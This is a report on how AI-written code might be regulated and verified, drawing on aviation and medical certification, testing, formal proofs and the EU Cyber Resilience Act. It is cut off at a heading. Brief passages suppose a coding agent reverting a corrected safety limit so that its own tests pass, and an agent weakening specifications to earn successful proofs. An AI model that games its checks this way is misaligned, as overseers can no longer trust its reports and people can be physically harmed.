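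Engineers at Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO have built a coding assistant for these conditions. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes how the assistant receives the text of the requirements that each function must meet. In one example, a function must check that the engine runs at 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute, and the comment above the code includes the requirement's number. Developers can run the checking tool themselves rather than leave that to the agent, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check." Nine developers tried the assistant on real projects for two weeks and used the checking tool more than any other, including on code they had written by hand.

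Their experiment also shows why passing automatic checks is weak evidence of code quality. They scored AI-written functions and AUMOVIO's own released code against the same rules. The AI's C code broke fewer of them, which Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute to how the checkers score code rather than to better code. The checkers only match patterns in the text and cannot follow data through a program. General models can also have difficulty with the coding rules themselves. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite Umer, who found in 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot produced no code that complied with MISRA C++, a widely used set of rules for safety-critical programs, unless told to.

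Others want AI to do more of the development process. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic, 2026) describes a set of tools that turns a few specifications into running code and also generates the architecture, simulations and tests. The researchers tried the tools on a complete vehicle test bench, for functions that control how a car speeds up and slows down. The bench is a valuable safeguard because it measures what the vehicle does, while AI-written tests may repeat the AI's misreading of a specification.

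### What regulators have said about AI-written code

Regulators have so far concentrated on AI inside products, such as a model that recognises runways, and have said much less about AI that writes ordinary code. The clearest statement about AI tools is in a paper that EASA prepared for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if the company fully and independently verifies its output, but that a company relying on unverified output for safety should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. This extends the old principle to AI without relaxing it. EASA also warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people need a workable role and the training for it.

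EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. The agency had not yet published its replies to the comments by September 2026, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

The standards bodies are moving slowly too. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It may become the first international standard to cover coding agents directly. A joint aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026 and was still a draft when Tan wrote in October, but it covers AI that runs on the aircraft rather than coding agents.

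In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on medical devices that contain generative AI. It acknowledged that such devices may accept too wide a range of inputs for the usual tests to be practical, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). But the existing tests still work for an AI-written program that calculates an insulin dose, because once the code exists it gives the same answer to the same input every time.

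### Cost and safety record

The best public figures on cost come from the American space shuttle. NASA held its software to similar discipline, with separate teams for writing and checking it. In *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), the journalist Charles Fishman reported that 260 people maintained 420,000 lines of code for $35 million a year. He reported that the last 11 versions had 17 errors in total, while comparable commercial programs would have had about 5,000.

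That is about $83 per line each year. If the heating app had 100,000 lines, the same care would cost $8.3 million a year. At €60 a flat, its 5,000 flats bring in €300,000. Aircraft makers can afford such methods because they spread the cost over expensive machines and because a single crash costs far more. Smaller expenses also add up for a twelve-person firm. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA charged $24,335 to review an ordinary device application, or $6,084 for a small company, and preparing the evidence costs much more than the fee.

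Airlines have an excellent safety record. According to the International Air Transport Association, they made 40.6 million flights in 2024 and had seven fatal accidents, about one per 5.8 million flights. Software standards are only part of the reason, along with better engines, training and accident investigation. Their contribution is hard to measure because there are no uncertified airliners for comparison.

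Where certified flight software has contributed to accidents, the requirements have usually been at fault. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight computers mishandled a rare pattern of false sensor readings. The code followed its specification, but the designers had not foreseen that pattern. This suggests that DO-178C is good at making programs match their specifications and much weaker at finding mistakes in the specifications. AI coding agents also tend to fail where the request is incomplete, so a rule that copied DO-178C would do little about an important cause of defects in AI-written code.

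### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

The most serious example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total. In both, a system called MCAS did what Boeing had specified and repeatedly pushed the nose down, because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the category that corresponds to level C, because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. With a higher rating, Boeing could hardly have justified relying on a single sensor. During development, it also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not learn of the change.

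American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed the engineers who served as its approvers. A committee of the US House of Representatives published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the approvers who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who may serve as an approver and banned manufacturers from interfering with them.

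Delegation is reasonable because no agency can employ enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, and flying became safer during the decades when the FAA delegated approvals. It failed here because the same company rated the hazard, later changed the design, and employed the people who approved the result. A law that required deployers to have their own staff review AI-written code would recreate that combination in thousands of firms, with no agency like the FAA to oversee them. If the heating firm may decide for itself that its temperature code is low-risk, a rule for high-risk code will not apply to it.

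### Applying these methods to a web app

Aircraft software has a short list of known hazards, since engineers can work out what happens if, for example, a flap moves at the wrong moment. Its requirements stay stable for years, and one authority can ground the fleet. A web app may change several times a day, attackers look for uses that nobody planned, and often no authority knows the app exists. Some certification methods still work despite these differences.

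Risk tiers transfer best to ordinary software, because they let a firm concentrate on its most dangerous code. But DO-178C, IEC 62304 and ISO 26262 all base their tiers on physical harm. The leaked addresses in case A and the wiped records in case C would fall into the lowest tier of each, since nobody was hurt directly. A scheme for ordinary software needs tiers for leaks of private data and for the loss of records that customers cannot replace. The 737 MAX suggests that someone other than the seller should set the tiers.

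Other software can adopt traceability for its sensitive parts. The clerical work used to take hours, but an agent can now do it. AUMOVIO's method, which puts a requirement's number in the comment above the code, takes little effort. *CertiA360* (2025) describes a tool that automates some of the paperwork for DO-178C, though its makers are still testing it on aerospace projects. A person still has to write the requirements and confirm that the links are correct, because an agent can attach a plausible number to the wrong function. For the heating app, the requirements might be a page of rules such as "no radiator above 50 degrees", each with a test.

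Independent checking can carry over too, at some expense. A firm of twelve may have no second person who understands the code, but it can have an outsider write the tests for the sensitive rules without seeing the agent's work. This would take hours rather than weeks, because the rules fill one page.

The detailed test coverage that level A requires isn't worth the effort for most apps, because their most common serious faults are missing protections. No one can qualify the model, but any developer can adopt the principle behind qualification, which is that someone has to check a tool's output if no one has shown the tool to be reliable.

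Approval before each release is the hardest practice to transfer to ordinary software, because the risk there lies largely in the updates. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that software failures caused 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls it examined from 1992 to 1998, and that 192 of those 242 (79%) came from changes companies made after the first release. A single inspection before launch would have missed those defects, as it would have missed case C. Checking every update as thoroughly as the first version would stop a firm from releasing daily.

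The FDA lets manufacturers of devices that contain AI get a "predetermined change control plan" approved in advance, which lists the changes they may make later and the tests each must pass. Innolitics cites a GE HealthCare product that has gone through repeated releases under such a plan. A deployer could similarly release routine changes after automatic tests but require a second person to review any change to sensitive code. It could also record which model wrote each change. EASA's guidance on changes to flight software already lists a new version of a tool among the things a company must assess, and a new AI model would count as one.

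The single-regulator model would not work for AI-generated software, because an agency that tried to examine every application would never catch up. The FDA cleared a record 390 software devices in 2025, by Innolitics' count, while Deng and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-written applications from open-source projects alone. An agency could inspect a sample, or concentrate on software that controls equipment or holds sensitive data. For the rest, it could rely on firms' own evidence, with liability when that evidence is false.

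## Testing, automated review and mathematical proof in place of human reading

Aircraft makers trust a compiler's output because they test the compiled program, not because anyone has read it. A law on AI-written software could likewise require evidence of what the software does, whether or not a person has read the code. That evidence can come from tests, static analysis, a second AI model or mathematical proof, each of which misses some kinds of mistake.

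### The dispute over unread code

Robert C. Martin, the author of *Clean Code*, started a public argument on 23 July 2026 when he announced on X that he no longer read the code his AI agents wrote. In the post, which Seemann quotes, he said he could not benefit from the agents' speed if he read their code. Instead, he put them under "extreme constraints", including unit tests, tests written as plain-language scenarios, quality measures and mutation testing.

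According to *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), a blog post by the company Noqta, Martin compared AI-written code to compiler output, which programmers don't review either. The comparison fits only partly, because a compiler receives exact instructions, while an agent guesses at what its instructions leave out. The heating app got its limit of 80 degrees from such a guess.

*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) described a split on X between programmers who insisted on reading every line and those who thought reading code was a bad habit. Kindel, who has programmed since 1981, agreed with Martin but argued with both camps. Three Dots Labs, a programming blog, argued for reading the code when customers depend on the software, because the risk of an outage is too big, but conceded that 50,000 lines of AI-written code are much harder to review than the same amount written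 by a person.

Martin's method kept changing. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes him writing on 19 August that controlling the agents was hard, focused work, "even though I barely look at the code". He then had agents diagnose faults in the running app, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit found. Seemann mentioned that by October Martin had backed away from using a harness, the set of checks and tools around an agent. A regulator should therefore hesitate to write any one programmer's method into law.

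Seemann first reacted to the July post by asking how anyone can know that unread code is correct. He answers that engineers make predictions about a program, then run checks that could prove those predictions wrong. Reading the code is one of several such checks. A programmer quoted by Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, says that "verified" used to mean that you had read the code, but now has to mean that it has been checked by tests, by automated gates or, where judgement matters, by you.

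### Tests, and tests of the tests

Unit tests check one small part of a program at a time. A test can reveal a failure only on an input that someone chose, which is why the bills page in case A passed all its tests.

In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) has an agent derive tests from a written specification, including as many unusual cases as it can find, before it writes the program. The agent then turns the tests into a script that runs without an AI model, so no model can invent a passing result. Bouchery admits that the results are still only as reliable as the tests.

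Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect mistakes. A tool makes many small changes to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they do not detect that change. If they detect 150 of 200 changes, the mutation score is 75%. Minudel (2026), in *How I added mutation testing to my loop*, found that letting agents write the tests after the code and then applying mutation testing gave the same quality as writing the tests first, with less time and computing. This is one consultant's experience, not a controlled comparison.

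Like test coverage, mutation testing cannot detect missing code. It alters only existing code, so the tests for the bills page could have had a perfect score.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Case B shows how a mistake can pass through several checks. The agent sets the radiator limit at 80 degrees, then writes a test that requests 95 degrees and expects the app to reduce this to 80. Suppose a heating engineer separately writes a test that makes the same request but expects no more than 50. The table shows the result of each test with the agent's limit, after a mutation tool changes that limit, and after somebody corrects it.

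| | Limit of 80 (the agent's) | Limit of 90 (mutated) | Limit of 50 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's test | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Engineer's test | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The agent's test fails when the limit is mutated, so it gets a good mutation score. But it checks only that the app does what the agent decided, and it also fails when the limit is right. If a developer corrected the limit and then told the agent to make all the tests pass, the agent might change it back to 80.

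Suppose an agent forgets a safety rule in 20 of 100 programs. If an independent tester forgets the same rule 20% of the time, the error goes undetected in 4 programs. If the same model writes the tests and forgets the rule in 80% of the cases where it forgot it in the code, the error goes undetected in 16. These figures are invented, but they show why testing adds little when the tests share the code's assumptions. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, likewise calls automated testing problematic when agents write both the code and its tests.

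Separating testing from fixing reduces the problem. Willison (2026) described how he and Alex Garcia responded to an AI security audit of their software. For most of the faults, one of them created a test that exposed the fault and the other fixed it, using agents that ran different models. Using different models helps less than involving two people, because large models tend to make the same mistakes.

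### Static analysis and AI reviewers

Static analysis tools are fast and apply the same rules to every change. But a general tool has no information about what the program is for. It can flag a variable that does not exist, but it has no basis for flagging the number 80 when that is the wrong value, or a page that shows a bill to anyone who requests it.

All three heating failures are logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of having language models look for them, and the simplest worked best, so deployers may not need an elaborate system to get some benefit from an AI reviewer.

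How many defects an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the task. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. The systems ran the programs as well as reading them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by AI.

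False alarms are a separate problem. In September 2025 Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, asked two coding agents to find vulnerabilities in 11 large open-source web applications. Only 14% of Claude Code's reports and 18% of those from OpenAI's Codex were real. For the kind of flaw in case A, 22% of Claude Code's reports were real. Newer models probably do better.

An AI reviewer can be useful even if most of its reports are wrong. If a person needs ten minutes to check each report, 100 reports take about 17 hours and yield 14 real vulnerabilities, or about one every 70 minutes. The heating firm's human reviewer, who read everything, found one defect every two and a half hours. The ten minutes are a guess, and checking the reports does not reveal flaws that the AI missed.

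How a model looks for defects also affects whether it finds them. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports a finding by Category Labs, which develops software for a blockchain called Monad. Leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when they had to construct a mathematical proof about the same code. A proof can't be completed until someone resolves each doubtful step, including those a reviewer might skim past.

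### How a proof differs from a test

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that code satisfies a written specification. Suppose the heating app sets the radiator to the smaller of 50 and the tenant's requested temperature, *r*. A test can try individual values such as *r* = 20 and *r* = 95, while a proof covers every *r*. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than either, so the setting can never exceed 50.

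Real programs need thousands of such steps, and people make mistakes in long proofs. Verification engineers therefore write them in a language that a program called a proof checker can check line by line. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model writes a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for experts to examine carefully. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

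Until recently, cost was the obstacle to mathematically proving that software is correct. The best-known proven program is seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's hardware. Its proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, a ratio of about 23 to 1, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

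### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random inputs to open-source software and checks for crashes. Each of its fuzz tests is a small program that passes an input to the library.

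According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved a narrow property of 239 fuzz-test programs. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Random testing would have tried only some of those inputs. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and assume a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux.

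| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One kernel of 8,700 lines | 239 test programs built from 123 libraries |
| Property | The code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input | The program does not crash or misuse memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Effort | 20 person-years | A few weeks, with Claude writing the proofs |

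AI has made long proofs far cheaper, but the two projects proved different things. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, whereas the seL4 proof rules out wrong answers as its specification defines them. The multi-core version of seL4 remains unverified, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and Claude's proofs also leave out multithreading.

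The project also went beyond crashes in a few places. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression method, conforms to the published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. When the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known oddities.

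Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that could let a malicious input overwrite memory. The proofs for the patched libraries apply to the corrected code, so they guarantee nothing for a business that still runs the old version.

Other groups are extending such proofs to more common machines and more useful properties. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented a proof that covers a whole program on x86 processors, which businesses use far more than RISC-V. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.

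None of the three heating failures involves a crash. The bills page shows a neighbour's bill without any error, the radiator heats to 80 degrees as instructed, and the script deletes the billing records and exits normally. All three programs could be proved never to crash, so a law that accepted the label "formally verified" would allow them.

### Who decides that the specification is right

The proof about the radiators would work equally well with the wrong limit. The smaller of *r* and 80 never exceeds 80, and a checker would accept a proof of that too. Mathematics can't show that 50 is the right limit for these flats, so a person who knows about radiators and burns has to decide it.

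Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, point to two problems that a proof checker cannot fix. The mathematical model may not match the real program, and the specification may not match what people want. For example, when researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database system keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially gave the textbook description of the method, which had little to do with that system's code. Such descriptions from leading models scored nearly 100% for correct form but about 46% for matching the code.

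A specification can also make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a 2026 study in which a model had to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(*x*+2) is nine times 3^*x*. The model specified that *x* is a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Since the starting condition can never hold, anything follows from it, and the checker accepts 51. An agent rewarded for successful proofs has an incentive to weaken claims in ways like this.

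Even proofs made in good faith can cover less than customers assume. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a partnership to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. After a bug appeared in the system, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification work had established strong security properties for certain parts of it.

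Proof reduces how much people have to read. The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but nobody needs to read them because a checker has accepted them. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that people must trust, which would take 65 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. A heating app would need far fewer such lines, but someone would still have to read and understand them.

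### What a deployer would have to produce

A rule based on evidence could start from a short list of things the software must never do. For each release, the deployer would keep the list, the name of the person who approved each item, and the results of checks on that exact version. The heating firm's file might look like this.

| Rule | Who approves the rule | Evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
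|---|---|---|---|
| No radiator exceeds 50 degrees | A heating engineer | A proof that the app never requests more, and a thermometer reading in a flat | A radiator valve that sticks open |
| Tenants see only their own bills | The person responsible for tenants' data | A test that logs in as each of several tenants and requests the others' bills | Bills sent to the wrong email address |
| No update loses billing records | The landlord company's accountant | A trial run on a copy of the database, comparing totals before and after | Records that change while the real update runs |

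The file should also record which person or model wrote each check, so that an inspector can see whether the code's author also wrote its checks. The firm could test its checks with planted faults, such as a limit of 90 degrees, just as it could test its reviewers. For a proof, the firm would add the specification in ordinary language and every assumption about the machine. One person would sign the release. Seemann expects courts to look for a responsible person anyway, since a language model cannot be imprisoned.

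Automatic checks can run again at every merge for almost nothing, while required human reading takes the same hour for every 400 lines. That makes evidence from such checks much better suited to case C, which arrived with an update. Proofs may also become practical for individual business rules. Category Labs needed four person-weeks in July 2025 to prove by hand that every transaction its software accepts can pay its own fees, and expects that the work would now take less than one person-week with agents.

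The firm might still choose rules that are easy to meet, just as Boeing rated its own hazard too low. A regulator could limit this by publishing a minimum list of rules for each kind of software. For software that holds personal data, the list would include a rule on access to other people's records. It would also include many of the protections that users forget to request.

A list helps less with dangers specific to one product, where someone reading the code may notice a hazard that nobody thought to include. But the reader most likely to question the number 80 is a heating engineer, who could have supplied the right limit for the list without reading any code.

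## One set of rules for all software, or special rules for AI-written code

A list of things the heating app must never do works equally well for code from a person and code from an agent. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies the same principle to security. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and none of its duties depends on who or what wrote the code. Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

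### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Act puts most of its duties on the manufacturer. As under the Product Liability Directive, the heating app's manufacturer is the firm. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, the firm must assess the app's security risks, take them into account from planning to maintenance, and keep the assessment up to date. The app must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It also needs secure default settings and suitable controls against unauthorised access, and a bills page without an access check lacks those controls.

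The firm must also take care that outside components, including free libraries, do not make the app insecure. It must keep a machine-readable list of these components, called a software bill of materials, that covers at least those the app uses directly. An agent can add several libraries in an afternoon, so the list is easy to neglect.

After release, the firm has to fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. It must carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews", but the Act does not require a person to do them. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance on the Act, explains that regularly repeating the same tests isn't enough, because new threats may require new tests.

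Every product needs a conformity assessment before it is sold, to show that it meets the requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on what the product mainly does.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most apps, probably including the heating app | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, smart door locks | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
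| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual computers | An outside body, or a European security certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European certificate if the Commission demands one; otherwise as in class II |

A firm that assesses its own app writes a technical file, signs a declaration that the app complies, and publishes the CE mark. Makers of class I products may not be able to assess their own products in practice. No standard had yet received the official recognition that the Act requires, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

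A manufacturer that breaks the main security or reporting duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for misleading the authorities is €5 million or 1%. The authorities must consider the size of the business when setting a fine.

### Software and harms outside the Act

The Act covers security, so it does little about case B, in which the agent set the radiator limit at 80 degrees. No attacker was involved, and the Act leaves such dangers to other product safety laws.

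It may also not cover case A. The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats a phone app that people install as a product, but not a web application that they use only through a browser, unless the web application supports the functions of a product. If the bills page belongs to the phone app, the Act covers the page and the firm's servers behind it. If the tenants only open it in a browser, the Act probably doesn't apply.

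This is a large gap for AI-written software. The strongest evidence of danger comes from the audit by Deng and colleagues, which examined web applications, and most of those are probably sites that people visit rather than install. EU privacy law still requires a business to protect the personal data on such a site, but the Act requires no security assessment or declaration before the site goes live.

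### Reporting within 24 hours

Since September, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the same first two reporting deadlines for both.

Suppose the bills page is part of the app, and on Monday at nine the firm becomes reasonably certain that somebody is using the flaw to collect addresses. It must give an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. If a correction is ready on Friday, the final report is due two weeks later. For a severe incident, it would be due one month after the fuller notification. The firm must also tell the affected users. As a small enterprise, it can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

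The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. The duty covers products already on sale, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

Case C may count as a severe incident, even though the firm's own script deleted the records. Severe incidents under the Act include events that damage a product's ability to protect the availability of important data. The manufacturer must also say whether it suspects a malicious cause, which would make little sense if only attacks counted. The incident report has to give the likely root cause, but not whether an agent wrote the script or whether anyone had read it.

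### When source code is a product

The Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 treats source code as a product when a business supplies it to customers commercially. In one example from *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a company that licenses code to a customer as a plain text file is responsible for the code it developed, but not for the customer's later changes. In the final version, the treatment of open-source software also depends on whether the supply is commercial, according to Orrick. A publisher who charges for the software counts as its manufacturer, while software given away free generally stays outside the Act.

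The draft adds in a footnote that a business is not liable under the Product Liability Directive for supplying mere source code. The same source code can therefore be a product under the security law but not under the liability law.

The rule on source code also raises the question of whether companies that sell coding agents must meet the Act's security requirements for each piece of code the agents write. A customer could argue that they must, because a company that charges money and delivers code has supplied a product. The provider would answer that the code did not exist until the customer asked for it, and that the customer owns it and puts it on the market. The provider's answer fits the draft's example better, because the company in that example had written its code before licensing it. But the example was not about agents, and the Commission may still issue separate guidance on how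 the Act relates to the AI Act.

### Software that agents change every day

The Act treats a product as new after a substantial modification, meaning a change that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The manufacturer must then reassess it. If every update counted as a substantial modification, no firm could release software daily.

The consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) reports that the final guidance judges a change by its effect on security risk, so its size doesn't decide whether it is a substantial modification. The March draft gives the example of a "remember me" option that keeps users logged in. The feature is tiny, but it stores a token that a thief could use, so it is a substantial modification if the original risk assessment did not consider that danger. Adding group chat to a messaging app is a much bigger job, but it is not a substantial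 modification if the manufacturer planned for it and dealt with the risks from the start.

Security fixes usually don't count. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final text makes an exception for fixes that bring new or increased risks the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by opening a new connection to the outside world. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final guidance for making routine fixes less likely to lead to heavy compliance work.

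This test is harder to apply when an agent writes the code, because agents sometimes add things nobody requested. A developer who asks for a tidier login page may also get a "remember me" option. The firm therefore has to classify each change by what the code now does, not by what the developer asked for.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the heating firm merges 20 changes every working day, or about 400 a month. If a person spends three minutes deciding whether each one is substantial, that takes 20 hours a month, and three minutes is hardly enough to spot a stored token. An automatic check could instead pick out changes that add a library, open a connection, store a new kind of data or affect the login. If it selected 40 changes a month, a person could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in ten hours. The check would miss risks that don't fit its patterns, but a firm that releases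 daily will need something like it.

A substantial modification to an ordinary app requires fairly little work, because the firm does the new assessment itself and, as Orrick points out, can reuse its tests and documents for the unchanged parts. But a firewall maker has to tell the outside body about any change that may affect compliance and get additional approval, so it could not let agents make such changes every day.

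Firms can also reduce the number of substantial modifications by writing a first risk assessment that covers everything they might add in the next few years. This is sensible if they also work out the protections for each planned feature. But an AI agent can easily write pages of imagined features and risks, and an inspector would have to judge whether the firm had prepared for any of them.

Most of the Act does not apply to products that went on sale before 11 December 2027 until they are substantially modified. The March draft would require their makers to be able to show that later updates were not substantial modifications. A firm whose AI agents have made thousands of changes would struggle to show this without a record of them. Orrick adds that even a substantial modification does not require the maker to bring the whole product into compliance.

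### When an agent also writes the paperwork

Carolin Kemper, a researcher at Germany's National Institute for Public Administration, argues in *Bad vibes for vibe coding?* that the Act will do little in practice to stop companies from selling insecure AI-written code. She notes that the Act never expressly requires a person to think about the risks. A company could have one agent write the software, the risk assessment, the technical file and the test reports. Most manufacturers assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company would read any of it unless an authority asked.

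Kemper concludes that the flaws would come to light only when someone suffers damage, and that liability will be the main remedy. But she sees some use in the list of components. Models sometimes recommend libraries that do not exist, and often repeat the same invented names. Criminals can publish malicious code under those names and wait for an agent to install it, a trick called "slopsquatting". The list gives a firm a chance to notice, though somebody still has to check that each library is genuine.

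The law firm Bristows is more optimistic about the Act's effect. In *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?*, it concludes that the Act does not, but doubts that a company could meet the requirements if agents wrote much of its code and nobody did the design, documentation and security work. It thinks companies that supervise their tools properly should have no difficulty, and that a second pair of eyes may even improve their code.

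Kemper and Bristows can both be right, because one describes how easily a company could appear to comply and the other describes what real compliance takes. How much the two differ depends on enforcement. Companies wrote empty compliance documents long before AI, but an agent can now produce a convincing one in minutes, so inspectors learn less from them. They would learn more by testing the product. Anyone can test the heating app by logging in as one tenant and requesting another's bill, whatever the technical file contains.

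Kemper's doubts about automated checks are less persuasive. She wrote when people used vibe coding mainly for hobby projects, and AI systems have since become good at finding some kinds of vulnerability. But the checks still need rules that somebody has thought about, which the Act does not ensure.

### Coding tools under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their providers have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. In 2026 the EU postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

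A coding agent is not normally on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories and matches each with the laws its actions trigger. For coding agents, it lists the Act's transparency duties (Article 50) and, if the code goes into a covered product, the Cyber Resilience Act. It also notes that a draft security standard lists agents' open-ended code execution as a risk.

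Article 50 mostly concerns the company that provides the AI system. That company must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, which users of coding agents already know. It must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video as artificial in a form that computers can detect. The article does not mention source code, and whether "text" includes it is a matter of interpretation.

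The finished software's function matters much more. Suppose the heating firm uses an agent to build one program that ranks job applicants with an AI model and another that controls radiators with ordinary code. The ranking program is a high-risk system, and would still be one if people had typed every line. The radiator program is not an AI system, so the AI Act does not regulate it. The delay to the high-risk duties therefore does not affect the tenant with the burned arm.

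### What American agencies ask of software suppliers

The United States has no general security law for software. Its main federal guidance is the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists good practices for protecting code from tampering, building secure programs and dealing with vulnerabilities. Under the framework, an organisation can check code by having a person read it, running tools on it, or both. NIST published the current version, 1.1, in February 2022 and a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025.

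A July 2024 supplement on generative AI is for organisations that build AI models or put them into their products. It covers topics such as protecting training data and the model itself from attackers. A firm deciding how to treat ordinary code written by a model has to rely on the general framework, which applies to all code.

For a few years, the government used this framework to set conditions for its suppliers. In September 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to use only software whose producers had attested that they followed the NIST practices. On the official form, released in March 2024, a senior person at the supplier signed a statement that the company built its software in secure environments, tracked where code and components came from, and used automated tools or similar methods to look for vulnerabilities. The form applied equally to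 hand-written and AI-written code and did not require anyone to read the code.

President Biden ordered the government in January 2025 to start checking these statements. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement because it considered the system burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs from its suppliers and may still ask for the form. American deployers never had to sign it to sell to private customers.

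The withdrawal points to a weakness in self-declarations. A signature gives the government somebody to blame, but if nobody checks the statement, careful and careless companies file the same form. Kemper's objection to the European system is similar.

### The case for special rules

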